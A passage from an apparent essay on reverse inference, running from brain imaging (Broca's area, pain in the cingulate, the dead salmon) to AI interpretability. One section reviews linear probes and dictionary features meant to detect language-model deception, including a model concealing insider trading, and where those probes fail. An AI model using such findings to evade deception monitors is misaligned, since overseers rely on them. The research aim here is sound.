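2. In other experiments, area Z was active when people were using mental process X.
3. So people use process X in task A.

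In one of his examples, people played an economic game in which they could punish players who had let them down. A region called the dorsal striatum became active when they punished someone, and the researchers took this activity to reflect the rewarding side of punishment. Another team scanned rats and found more activity in the striatum while pups were suckling than after a dose of cocaine. They concluded that suckling is more rewarding than cocaine.

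As a deduction, the argument is invalid. It has the same form as "if it has rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it has rained". A burst pipe or a street cleaner could also have made the street wet. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. The conclusion would follow if area Z were active only when people used process X, but researchers can rarely claim that about a region.

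### The inference as a matter of probability

Doctors also reason from effects to causes when they diagnose an illness from its symptoms, and they can have good grounds for a diagnosis without being certain of it. Bayes's theorem shows how good the grounds are. If X is the mental process and Z is activity in the area, then

P(X | Z) = P(Z | X) P(X) / [P(Z | X) P(X) + P(Z | not X) P(not X)].

Here P(X), the prior, is how probable it is, before anyone looks at the scan, that the process is taking place, and P(X | Z), the posterior, is how probable it is once the activity is known.

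Poldrack applied the formula to inferring language use from activity in Broca's area. He took his figures from BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers, and counted the comparisons that reported activity in a cube of brain 20 millimetres wide.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Active in the cube | 166 | 199 |
| Not active in the cube | 703 | 2,154 |

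The posterior follows from these four numbers and a prior.

1. Of the 869 language comparisons, 166 reported activity, so P(Z | X) = 166/869, or about 0.191.
2. Of the 2,353 others, 199 did, so P(Z | not X) = 199/2,353, or about 0.085.
3. With a prior of 0.5, the posterior is 0.191 × 0.5 / (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5), or about 0.69.

Someone who gave language a 50% chance beforehand should therefore be 69% confident of it after seeing the activity. The ratio of the first two results is about 2.3. This ratio is called the Bayes factor, and it is the number by which the evidence multiplies the odds. By a common convention, a factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence and a factor above 10 is strong.

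The Bayes factor depends on how selectively the area responds to language. If every task activated the area, the factor would be 1 and the activity would be no evidence of language. Poldrack found that the factor also varied with the size of the cube, from 4.5 for one 4 millimetres wide to 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. The part of the brain that researchers often equate with Broca's area has about the volume of a 28-millimetre cube. Fedorenko found voxels that respond to language next to voxels that respond to demanding tasks in general, which may explain some of the variation, since a bigger cube is more likely to contain both.

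The prior matters just as much. With Poldrack's counts, a prior of 10% rises only to 20%, while a prior of 90% rises to 95%. Language comparisons made up 27% of the database, and using that as the prior gives 45%, so most of the comparisons with activity in the cube were not about language. The prior should be the probability of the process given the task that people were doing, so it varies between experiments. If they were reading sentences, they were certainly using language and the scan adds little. Researchers usually use reverse inference to explain activity they did not expect, and in those cases the prior is low and the conclusion is weakest.

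The other probabilities are uncertain too. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* (2020) points out that brain imaging studies with few participants and many statistical tests tend to inflate P(Z | X), which makes reverse inferences look better than they are.

### A region "selective for pain"

Nine years later, a larger database led to a much bolder claim about the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, an area on the inner surface of the brain just above the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves. This area is active in so many experiments that researchers had connected it with pain, emotion, working memory, conflict between possible responses and the detection of salient events, meaning ones that stand out. In *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015) looked for the best general description of what it does. They had already inferred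 in 2003, from activity they located there, that the pain of social rejection shares mechanisms with physical pain.

Lieberman and Eisenberger used Neurosynth, a program that automatically collects the locations of reported brain activity and the frequently used words from published papers. In June 2015 it covered 10,903 studies. They first looked at the probability of activity given a term, P(Z | X), and found at least some activity in the region for all 21 terms they tried. When they looked at the probability of a term given activity, P(X | Z), only "pain", "painful" and "noxious" were still associated with activity across most of the region.

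For a closer comparison, they tested the terms "pain", "executive", "conflict" and "salience" at eight evenly spaced points. "Pain" was statistically significant at seven of the points, "conflict" at one, and the other two terms at none. When they ranked all the psychological terms in the database, "pain" came first at six points. They concluded that pain was the best psychological description of the region's function.

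Tal Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, disagreed in a blog post, *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain* (2015). He accepted that parts of the region are active more often in studies of pain than in many other studies, as he and his colleagues had reported in 2011, but he rejected the word "selective", partly because of the terms Lieberman and Eisenberger had chosen for comparison. Neurosynth had more than 3,000 terms, and several that the two researchers left out of their main analysis, such as fear, reward and the control of automatic bodily functions, were also associated with the region.

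Lieberman and Eisenberger answered that they regarded fear and bodily arousal as part of the same family of explanations as pain. They had used "selective" to mean only that pain was a more reliable source of activity than the other terms of interest. Yarkoni replied in *Still not selective* (2015) that anyone uninterested in pain could then call the region selective for fear. He proposed a stricter definition, under which a region is selective for a function if it is strongly associated with that function and only negligibly with all the readily available alternatives. Researchers would also have to make sure that those alternatives included the main candidates in the literature.

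The two sides also disagreed about which statistic to use. Lieberman and Eisenberger ranked terms by their Z-scores, which measure how confident one can be that an association exists. A Z-score increases with the amount of data as well as with the strength of the association. Yarkoni gave the example of a drug trial with 3,000 patients, which might produce a higher Z-score than a trial of talking therapy with 100, even if the therapy worked better. Lieberman and Eisenberger had avoided posterior probabilities because these are often exaggerated for terms with few studies. Yarkoni agreed that they can be, but thought the remedy was to wait for more studies.

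Even the posterior probabilities on the Neurosynth website need careful interpretation, because Yarkoni built the site to assume a prior of 50% for every term. This makes rare and common terms easier to compare, but only about 3.5% of the studies mention pain. If activity at some point is three times as probable in studies that mention pain as in those that do not, the posterior is 75% with a prior of 50% but about 10% with a prior of 3.5%, and Yarkoni found that it was no higher than that in most of the region. "Motor", which appears in about 18% of studies, had a higher posterior than "pain" throughout the region, although its Z-scores were mostly lower.

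| Question about the region | Leading answer |
|---|---|
| Which term has the best-established association? | "Pain", at six of eight points |
| Which term is most probable if every term starts at 50%? | Varies by point: "experiencing", "abuse" and "dysregulation" at three that Yarkoni chose |
| Which of five terms is most probable given how often each appears? | "Motor" |

The contents of the database affected all three answers. Neurosynth counts words in papers, and a paper can mention pain even if its experiment didn't cause any. Pain is also unusually easy to produce in a scanner, using a device attached to the skin. Pictures meant to cause fear or disgust are usually mild in comparison. If the region contributed equally to pain and to other unpleasant states, it would probably still be active more often in studies of pain, because those studies use a stronger stimulus.

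In their 2016 letter *Pain in the ACC?*, Wager, Atlas and colleagues, including Yarkoni and Poldrack, identified 647 studies that reported activity within 8 millimetres of one of the points that Lieberman and Eisenberger had found selective for pain. They read the titles and abstracts of the first 240 to see what each study was about. Pain was the topic of 12%, and half were about cognition. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain* (2018) gives figures for single topics, including 19% for attention, 12% each for memory and emotion, and 8% for language.

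The 12% figure is a good reason not to infer pain from activity in the region, but the region could still respond preferentially to pain. Few studies are about pain, so 12% is probably about three times the share expected by chance, although the comparison is rough because Wager's team classified topics and Neurosynth counts words. The single-neuron recordings that Wager's team cited are stronger evidence against the label. They had revealed cells in the region that respond during foraging, attention, movement and the expectation of reward, and only a small minority that respond to pain. Wager and colleagues thought it was a mistake to look for a one- or two-word description of about 550 million neurons.

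In the most speculative part of their paper, Lieberman and Eisenberger had themselves suggested that the region monitors goals connected with survival, such as avoiding pain, hunger and rejection. Both Yarkoni and Wager's team pointed out that a region that does this is not selective for pain. The region's function is still uncertain. Yao, Liu and colleagues scanned 23 people during tasks involving threat, mental effort and painful heat to test whether a single process, adaptive control, could account for all three. Their paper, *Neural Mechanisms of Adaptive Control in the Anterior Mid-Cingulate Cortex* (2025), described the existing evidence for that idea as limited.

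### In defence of reverse inference

Reverse inference still has uses. *What Can Neuroimaging Tell Us About the Mind?* (2004) recommended it for using brain scans to inform psychology, provided that the structures concerned are well understood. Poldrack thought it useful for suggesting hypotheses, and wrote in a 2008 review that it would be most useful for guiding further experiments. He also described how to strengthen it. In a study of moral dilemmas, Joshua Greene and colleagues inferred from brain activity that some dilemmas engage emotion more than others. They also found that people took longer to approve of acts such as pushing someone off a bridge to save several others than to reject them, which they interpreted as a sign of emotional conflict. Evidence of this kind raises the prior probability that emotion is involved, so the conclusion depends less on the scan.

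Florian Hutzler argued in *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se* (2014) that Poldrack's calculation understates what a careful researcher can conclude, because it averages over every kind of task. A region that is active in many tasks may still distinguish well between the processes that could plausibly occur in one of them. For example, if a region responds to both faces and painful heat, its response to heat is irrelevant in an experiment where nobody is in pain.

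*In Defense of Reverse Inference* (2014), by the philosopher Edouard Machery, avoids priors by treating a reverse inference as a comparison of how probable two hypotheses make the observed activity. Poldrack's figures would then favour language over no language by 2.3 to 1, whatever the prior probability of language. This is a legitimate use of the evidence, but it does not establish how probable language is, which is often what people want to know. The result also depends on which hypotheses are compared. The activity may be more probable under "pain" than under "salience", but more probable still under a hypothesis that nobody has tested.

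Researchers can also treat reverse inference as a prediction and check how often it is right. In *Mapping cognitive ontologies to and from the brain*, Schwartz, Thirion and Varoquaux (2013) gathered scans of 486 people from 19 studies and labelled each scan with terms such as "face", "words" or "move". They trained a program on all the studies but one and had it predict the labels for the one left out. Its predictions were better than chance, though less successful for rare labels. They had to leave out whole studies because two scans from the same study resembled each other more than two scans with the same label, so the program could otherwise have done well by recognising the study. The labels described what people saw and did, so an experimenter could check them more easily than a label such as "conflict monitoring".

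### A feature labelled "deception"

Bayes's formula applies in the same way to a dictionary feature. In this invented example, a feature labelled "deception" is active on 90% of deceptive passages and 1% of all others, and one passage in a thousand is deceptive. A million passages would give the following counts.

| | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
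| Feature inactive | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,890 passages on which the feature is active, 900, or about 8%, are deceptive. The feature is still far more selective than Broca's area, with a Bayes factor of 90, about forty times Poldrack's 2.3. The share is low because honest passages are so common that even 1% of them is over ten times the number of deceptive passages on which the feature is active. For that share to reach half, the feature would have to be active on only 0.09% of honest passages.

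A test with equal numbers of deceptive and honest passages would hide the problem. The feature would be right 99% of the time when active, because the test in effect sets the prior at 50%, as Neurosynth did. Expecting the same 99% in ordinary use is the base-rate error. The feature could still be valuable for screening, since about one in twelve of the passages that activate it would be deceptive, compared with one in a thousand in a random sample.

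Researchers can run a language model on as many passages as they like and count how often a feature is active, whereas Poldrack had to rely on what other laboratories chose to study and report. The researchers still need to know which passages are deceptive and how common deception is where they intend to use the feature.

Some published results come close to the invented figures. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes to recognise deception from the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. A probe, like a dictionary feature, measures activity along a direction, but researchers choose a probe's direction to fit a category they already have in mind. The team trained one probe on pairs of honest and dishonest statements and another on short role-playing scenarios, then tested them in more realistic situations, such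 as one in which the model conceals insider trading. With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary conversations were wrongly flagged, their probe flagged 95–99% of the deceptive answers. If one answer in a thousand were deceptive, about 9% of the answers it flagged would be deceptive. The team considered such probes promising but not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

### Writing about lies and telling them

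Better numbers can correct the base-rate error, but not the mistake of confusing two meanings of "deceptive passage". In the invented example, the phrase could mean a passage in which the model is trying to mislead the person it is talking to, or one in which somebody deceives somebody else. A feature that picked out passages of the second kind without a single false alarm would be active on *Othello* and on a bank's advice about fraud. Someone who took its activity as a sign that the model was lying would be wrong almost every time, even though the label "deception" had passed every test of whether a passage described deception.

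In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found features connected with flattery, hidden backdoors in code and the making of biological weapons, besides the features for lying and power-seeking. They also found some for the "treacherous turn", a scenario in which an AI behaves well only until it is powerful enough to stop doing so. They called such features "safety-relevant" because they were plausibly connected with ways AI might cause harm, but were careful not to conclude that the model lied or sought power. A model trained on human writing would need some way to represent lies to predict what a character in a novel says next, so finding such a feature is not surprising whether the model is honest or dishonest.

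Later researchers have drawn stronger conclusions from activity in labelled parts. Sun and colleagues, for example, made a reverse inference from a capacity label when they took activity in their "Legal-Moral Evaluation" parcel to be the work of a control system.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reviewed research that describes AI failures in human terms, such as deception or self-preservation, and argued that the evidence should match the claim. A claim that a model produces misleading answers needs evidence about its behaviour, while a claim that a particular mechanism inside the model causes those answers needs an experiment that intervenes on the mechanism. This is because a correlation between internal activity and deception may come from something that tends to accompany deception. Gupta and colleagues note that probes may be responding, for example, to dramatic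 vocabulary, villainous characters, role-play or negative sentiment. Goldowsky-Dill's team had acknowledged that their probes could respond to deception as a topic.

To test this, Gupta and colleagues wrote honest passages that kept superficial features of deceptive ones and counted how often two of Goldowsky-Dill's probes classified them as deceptive. They presented the test as showing that apparent evidence of deception often comes from these features. A probe's false-alarm rate on ordinary conversations is therefore a poor predictor of its performance on honest conversations about fraud, where false alarms are most likely.

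The same review casts doubt on the examples used to measure how often a feature or probe is active during deception. Researchers cannot tell whether an answer is a lie without knowing what the model takes to be true. DeceptionBench, a set of test scenarios, had a reported 97.1% agreement with human judgement, but Gupta and colleagues found that 18% of its scenario prompts lacked the true answer a judge would need. Some tests also instruct a model to play a deceitful character, so when it says false things it may simply be following instructions.

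Language models often do the judging as well, and small choices can change the result. Gupta and colleagues repeatedly scored one set of answers from studies of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow material makes it misbehave more widely. Depending on the judge and the rule for borderline cases, the rate of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. If uncertainty of that size affected the labels "deceptive" and "honest", P(Z | X) and P(Z | not X) would both be unreliable, however precisely the researchers had measured the feature's activity.

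For many striking results, Gupta and colleagues recommended concluding only that a model behaved in a way that looked deceptive, for reasons still unknown. They did not object to describing AI in human terms or claim that models never deceive anyone. The model might have been confused by its instructions, playing a part, trying to finish its task, or pursuing a goal of its own. A feature labelled "deception" could be active in all four cases, so researchers would have to find something that differs between them, such as whether the behaviour persists when the instructions are clear and no one has asked the model to play a part.

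## Testing the method where there is nothing to find

Most of the experiments described so far were on systems that had something to find. A person reading sentences is using language, and a chatbot that refuses a request has some mechanism for refusing, so even a poor method may give a plausible result. One safeguard is to run the whole method on a system known to lack what researchers are looking for, and see whether it still produces a finding. This is called a null control, and the best-known one in brain imaging used a dead fish.

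### The dead salmon

*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) describes a brain scan of a salmon that was 18 inches long, weighed 3.8 pounds and "was not alive at the time of scanning". The researchers showed it photographs of people in social situations, for 10 seconds at a time with 12 seconds of rest between, and asked it to determine what emotion each person was feeling. In a fuller article, Bennett and colleagues reported using a 1.5-tesla General Electric scanner and later giving people the same task.

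They analysed the scans by subtraction, comparing activity during the photographs with activity at rest in each of 8,064 voxels. A voxel counted as active if p < 0.001, meaning that noise alone would produce so large a difference less than once in a thousand tests. Sixteen voxels passed, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column.

The number of tests explains most of this. With a threshold of 0.001, noise should produce about 8 active voxels (8,064 × 0.001). If the tests were independent, the chance of getting at least one would be 1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁶⁴, or about 99.97%. A scan of a human head has about 130,000 voxels, so the same threshold would give about 130 false positives.

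Sixteen is twice the expected number, and would occur less than 1% of the time if the voxels were independent. They aren't independent, because the software averages each voxel with its neighbours to smooth the image. As a result, false positives tend to appear in clumps, and their number varies widely from scan to scan. The team also left out a common adjustment for the similarity between consecutive scans, which may have added a few more false positives.

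The simplest correction for multiple comparisons, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of any false positive by the number of tests, which here gives a threshold of 0.05 / 8,064, or about 0.000006. This is too strict for brain scans because neighbouring voxels are so alike. Bennett and colleagues used two less strict methods. One limits the chance of any false positive, taking the smoothness of the image into account, and the other limits the expected share of false positives among the voxels reported. Neither left any active voxels, even when the team relaxed the limit from 5% to 25%.

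Every major software package already included such corrections, but many researchers did not use them. Bennett and colleagues found corrections in 74% of the relevant 2008 papers in the journal *NeuroImage*, in 60–75% of those in four other journals, and in only 9 of 42 posters at one conference. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a later count in which 41% of 241 studies reported no formal correction. Bennett's team did not conclude that brain imaging was worthless, and the salmon result is no reason to doubt findings that survive a proper correction.

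### Living people with no task

*Cluster failure* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2016) tested the standard corrections on scans of 499 healthy people resting in the scanner. The researchers invented timetables of stimuli, drew random groups of people, and analysed their scans as if they had been doing a task. Any activity that the software linked to the invented task was a false positive. They ran about 3 million of these analyses with three widely used packages, each set to report a false positive in no more than 5% of analyses.

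*Cluster failure* reports that tests of single voxels kept false positives within the 5% limit, but tests of clusters did not. In a cluster test, the researcher marks all the voxels above a fairly lenient threshold, and the software calculates whether any group of adjacent marked voxels is larger than noise would produce. The calculation assumed a pattern of smoothness that real scans do not have. In the worst cases, the false-positive rate was about 70%. A permutation test, which repeatedly reshuffles the data to measure how large clusters get by chance, came much closer to 5%.

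The paper at first suggested that these results cast doubt on about 40,000 studies. In *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), the three researchers replaced that figure with "a number of" studies and limited the warning to weakly significant results. A reply, *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, argued that cluster tests fail only when researchers set the initial threshold too low, and that this was already well known. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols answered this and other criticisms in *Cluster failure revisited* (2018). Researchers who used a cluster correction could have reported many more false positives than they expected, but strong results, or those from a strict threshold, were much less likely to be false positives.

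Results also depend on analysis choices that no single correction covers. For *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave the same set of scans to 70 research teams. The scans came from 108 people making risky decisions, according to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*. The teams answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether activity in a particular region was related to some feature of the task. No two teams analysed the data in the same way.

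For one question, 84.3% of the 70 teams reported a significant result. For each of three others only 5.7% did, and for the remaining five between 21.4% and 37.1% did. Some teams gave different answers even though their maps of activity had been very similar at an earlier stage. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues combined the teams' results, they found substantial agreement about which regions were active. Much of the disagreement therefore probably arose late, when teams turned a map into a yes or a no. The study measured how far a published finding depends on who does the analysis. It was not a null control, because nobody knew the right answers.

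### Language models with random weights

A convenient null control for a language model is a network with the same layers and connections but random weights. It has learned nothing and writes gibberish. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on such networks and labelled the resulting features. They used Pythia, a family of openly available models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and compared five versions of each. Two of these differ in how they treat the embedding, the list of numbers the model looks up for each token before the first layer.

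| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Step 0 | They used the model as it was before training began |
| Re-randomised | They replaced every weight with random numbers of the same average and spread |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | They did the same but kept the trained embeddings |
| Noise control | They kept the trained model but fed it fresh random numbers each time a token occurred |

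The team sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a label for each feature, then judged the label using an automated scoring method called fuzzing. The judge sees texts with some tokens marked and decides, from the label alone, whether the feature is active on those tokens. The score is the chance that the judge ranks a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

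In the 6.9-billion-weight model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to 0.5. The random versions did relatively badly in the smallest models, which agrees with earlier work at Anthropic, where label scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. So the test became less able to distinguish trained from random versions in the larger models, which people most want to understand.

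The noise control had all of the model's trained weights but no fixed connection between a token and the numbers that enter the network. Its features could not be labelled any better than chance, which suggests that the scores depended much more on that connection than on anything the model had learned.

Some of the published examples, all from the largest model, show what the labels were like:

| Version | What the feature was active on | Gist of the label |
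|---|---|---|
| Trained, layer 8 | "Development", in "Economic Development" | Economic growth, development and business |
| Step 0, layer 4 | "papers", including abrasive papers and vehicle documents | Written documents, such as academic or court papers |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept, layer 24 | "tasks" | Tasks, responsibilities or jobs |
| Re-randomised, layer 20 | "Stark", in "Starkville", "Stark Raving" and "Tony Stark" | People or bodies that own or have authority over something |

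The label for "Stark" is wrong. The label for "tasks" is more worrying because it's reasonable. A reader who saw it in a trained model might think the model had a concept of responsibility, when the feature only picks out a word.

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that distinguished the trained model from the random networks. For each feature they took pₜ, the share of its activity in the top-activating examples that fell on token t, and computed the entropy H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ. The entropy is zero if the feature is active on a single token and grows as its activity spreads over more tokens. It rose from layer to layer in the trained model, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in the random networks. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate labels.

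Their conclusion is narrower than the paper's title might suggest. They argue that a high average label score does not show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned, and they recommend routinely comparing results with those from random networks. They say they are not claiming that autoencoders find nothing more in a trained model than in a random one. They tested only one family of models, and they cite a study of networks trained on chess games in which autoencoders did considerably better with trained weights than with random ones.

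### Random dictionaries

The opposite experiment keeps the trained model and randomises the autoencoder. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports three such baselines, mainly with Gemma 2 2B. In the first, each feature has a fixed random direction, and only the rule for when the feature is active is trained. In the second, the directions are trained, and the rule is random apart from its threshold. The third, called "soft-frozen", trains each direction but keeps its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

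| Measure | Fully trained | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in the model's activity that the dictionary explains | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a known concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making a targeted change to what the model outputs | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row matters because steering and ablation are supposed to be stronger evidence than examples. If a largely random dictionary allows equally precise edits, successful edits are weak evidence that the dictionary's items correspond to the model's own features.

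However, these baselines are less random than they sound, because part of each autoencoder still learns from a trained model. In the soft-frozen version, a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction learned in training. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning. The soft-frozen baseline was also the one whose labels matched those of the fully trained autoencoders. These results suggest that the usual scores are too coarse to detect when an autoencoder has been severely handicapped, which is a serious fault in the scores but does not make the features arbitrary.

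Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activity made from directions they already knew. They invented 3,200 directions in a space of 100 dimensions, added about 20 at a time to make the activity, and trained four kinds of autoencoder to recover the directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, the autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth kind, TopK, recovered 43%, and it recovered 99.9% when all the directions were equally common. Heap's team mostly used TopK autoencoders. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activity well from directions that are mostly not the ones that produced it, and how often this happens depends heavily on the type of autoencoder.

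### Explanations as estimates

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, draw a general lesson from results like these. They argue that an explanation of a network is a statistical estimate. A researcher infers it from a limited number of inputs, and should report how uncertain it is and test it against explicit null models. They would do this as follows:

1. Choose a number that measures how well the explanation fits, such as the accuracy of a probe.
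2. Make B random versions of the network, apply the same method to each, and compute the same number.
3. Count the random versions that do at least as well as the real network. If there are k of them, then p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.01.

Méloux and colleagues tried this on BERT, training probes to tell from its activity whether a film review was positive or negative. Probes at every layer did much better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish any layer's probe from probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. When they repeated this with parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers beat the randomised copies. A researcher who had compared the probes only with guessing would have concluded that every layer encoded both sentiment and part of speech.

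A better threshold was enough to fix the error in the salmon study. Similarly, if an explanation changes with the random seed or the choice of texts, researchers can measure and report the variation. But Méloux and colleagues think interpretability's deeper problem is non-identifiability, which means that several incompatible explanations fit the system equally well. More data of the same kind will not help researchers choose between them.

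In a minimal example, a network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1, so the output always equals X. Someone who wants to know which unit produces the output can switch B off and find that A alone gives the right output every time. Someone else can switch A off and find the same for B. The results fit three explanations perfectly: A produces the output, B does, or both do. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because A and B are interchangeable.

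A different experiment, forcing A to be 1 when X is 0, does help. The output becomes 1, which the explanation "B does it" fails to predict. Forcing B has the same effect and rules out "A does it", leaving only the explanation that includes both units. The right interventions are easy to see in a network this small, but researchers do not know them in advance for a language model, where backup components may take over only on certain inputs. Méloux and colleagues regard finding them as an open problem.

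### What a random network passes on

A good reply to some of these results is that a random network, unlike a dead salmon, still takes in text and preserves much of its structure in the output. Heap's team gave a simple version of the argument. Suppose the numbers entering a layer are x = Dz, where z lists the strengths of a few underlying items and D holds their directions. If the layer multiplies x by a matrix of random weights W, the result is Wx = (WD)z. The directions have changed from D to WD, but the strengths z are the same, so an autoencoder could recover the same items. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, but small simulations suggested that random layers with a non-linear step preserve this kind of structure and may make it sparser.

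Méloux and colleagues found an example of this with place names. Using only the trained embeddings of Pythia 160M, a probe explained about 45% of the variation in the places' latitude and longitude. After the embeddings had passed through random layers, the figure was still about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so towards the end of the model. Most of the geographic information the probe could read was therefore already in the embeddings. The layers added to it, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

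Whether a random network is a proper null control depends on the claim being tested. The feature for "tasks" in a random network is active on the word "tasks", so a content label limited to that fact would be correct. Adding that the model had learned the concept would be a mistake.

Labels that name capacities can't be excused in the same way, because a network that writes gibberish cannot deceive anyone or refuse anything. The published examples from random networks concern words and kinds of words, so they don't show that these networks often yield labels such as "deception". But a random network could well have a feature for the word "lies", and a language model that labeled a feature for "tasks" as "responsibilities" might easily label that one "dishonesty".

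Researchers can choose the null model to suit the claim. They can keep the embeddings and randomise the layers to test whether the layers add anything, or randomise a single block to test whether that block matters. A partly trained copy can show when a feature appeared during training.

A null model can't test whether a feature's name is right. Suppose that a feature labelled "deception" in a trained model scores higher than the best feature in each of 100 random networks, so that p is about 0.01. This would be good evidence that training produced something. But "text about deception" or "dramatic dialogue" might describe the feature equally well, and random networks would probably have no good match for those labels either. Similarly, corrections for multiple comparisons couldn't settle the dispute over pain and the anterior cingulate, because both sides accepted that the region was active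 and disagreed about what to call it. To choose between names, researchers need cases where the names lead to different predictions, such as the hands and houses in Kanwisher's tests of the face area.

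## Deriving the categories from the data

As Uttal complained, an experimenter has to choose a mental category before looking for it in the brain. In 2010 Russell Poldrack imagined that fMRI had been invented in the 1860s. Researchers would have scanned people using the faculties that Thomas Reid and his follower Dugald Stewart had listed. They would almost certainly have found regions that were reliably active for each faculty and concluded that the faculties were real.

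Almost any two tasks produce different activity somewhere in the brain, so a researcher who subtracts the activity in one task from the activity in the other will usually find a region to name. Finding one is poor evidence for the mental category it is named after. Since the early 2000s, several groups of neuroscientists have therefore tried to revise the list of mental categories as well as the map of where they are located in the brain.

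### One label for everything a region does

In 2005 Cathy Price and Karl Friston proposed that a brain region's name should account for every task that engages it, not only the one its discoverers used. Their main example was an area on the underside of the left hemisphere that some laboratories had connected with written words and others with the visual properties of objects. It was also active when blind people read Braille, so a name that refers to vision was unlikely to be right. Price and Friston suggested "sensorimotor integration", because all the tasks seemed to require people to link something they sensed with a response, such as a name or an action.

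Michael Anderson collected evidence that the same difficulty arises throughout the brain. For *Neural reuse* (2010), he compiled 1,469 published comparisons from eleven kinds of task, including vision, emotion, language, mathematics and reasoning. When he divided the cortex into 66 regions, a typical region was active in nine of the eleven kinds of task. When he divided it into almost a thousand, a typical region was still active in about four. Anderson concluded that the brain constantly puts existing parts to new uses, and that tasks differ less in which regions they use than in how those regions work together.

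Some of this overlap probably comes from the tasks. Someone who does sums in a scanner must also look at the numbers and press a button, and subtracting the activity recorded during a control task may not remove all of that. A large region may also contain specialised neighbours, as Fedorenko found in Broca's area. The drop from nine to four fits this explanation, although small regions would score lower anyway because each contains fewer of the reported points of activity.

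If Anderson is even roughly right, a name that covers everything a region does must be very general and will therefore carry little information. Suppose the eleven kinds of task are equally common. If only one activates a region, seeing the region active identifies the kind of task, which gives log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. If nine activate it, the same observation gives log₂ (11/9), or about 0.3 bits. "Sensorimotor integration" also has the advantage that "destructiveness" had over "murder". Counterexamples are hard to think of because nearly every task in a scanner links something sensed to a response.

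A general label can still be informative if it comes with a rule. "Resistor" applies to parts in both a radio and a toaster, and an engineer can predict what either part will do in an unfamiliar circuit because the voltage across a resistor equals the current times the resistance. Nobody has a comparable rule for sensorimotor integration. Anderson's later book *After Phrenology* (2014) favours replacing the single word with a profile that records how much each kind of task engages the region. A profile preserves much more of the evidence, but it still relies on general labels such as "language", "emotion" and "reasoning" for the tasks.

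### Testing a list of categories

To write down and test the list of mental processes, Poldrack and his colleagues built the Cognitive Atlas, an online catalogue that lists the processes separately from the tasks psychologists use to measure them. Contributors can record that one process is a kind or part of another, and which comparison between experimental conditions is supposed to measure each process. Keeping processes and tasks separate guards against the confusion that Uttal criticised.

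If two entries on the list are different processes, brain activity should distinguish them. In 2010 Agatha Lenartowicz, Poldrack and colleagues tested this on the supposed components of cognitive control, the ability to keep one's behaviour in line with a goal. A program trained on published results could distinguish some of the components, such as working memory and response inhibition, but it did poorly with task switching. This is a reason to doubt that task switching is a separate process, but not proof, since two processes could depend on different cells within the same voxels. A successful test can also mislead. If the studies of one process mostly used pictures and the studies of another mostly used sounds, the program may be detecting that difference instead.

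Schwartz and colleagues, who predicted labels for scans from unfamiliar studies, reduced that risk by choosing terms for experimental procedures rather than mental processes. They took all 19 terms from an existing catalogue. A test like theirs can expose a bad category, but researchers have to derive the categories from the data to find a better one.

### Self-regulation in 59 measures

Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues, including Poldrack, tried this with behaviour in *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery* (2019). They studied self-regulation, the ability to control one's behaviour for the sake of long-term goals, which psychologists measure with both questionnaires and tasks, such as stopping a movement at a signal. They had 522 people complete 22 surveys and 37 tasks online, and included measures of other things, such as personality, so that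 the analysis could show which measures belonged to self-regulation, or whether it was a coherent category at all.

They then used factor analysis, which treats each person's score on a measure as a weighted sum of a few hidden quantities, called factors, plus an error:

score = a₁F₁ + a₂F₂ + … + error.

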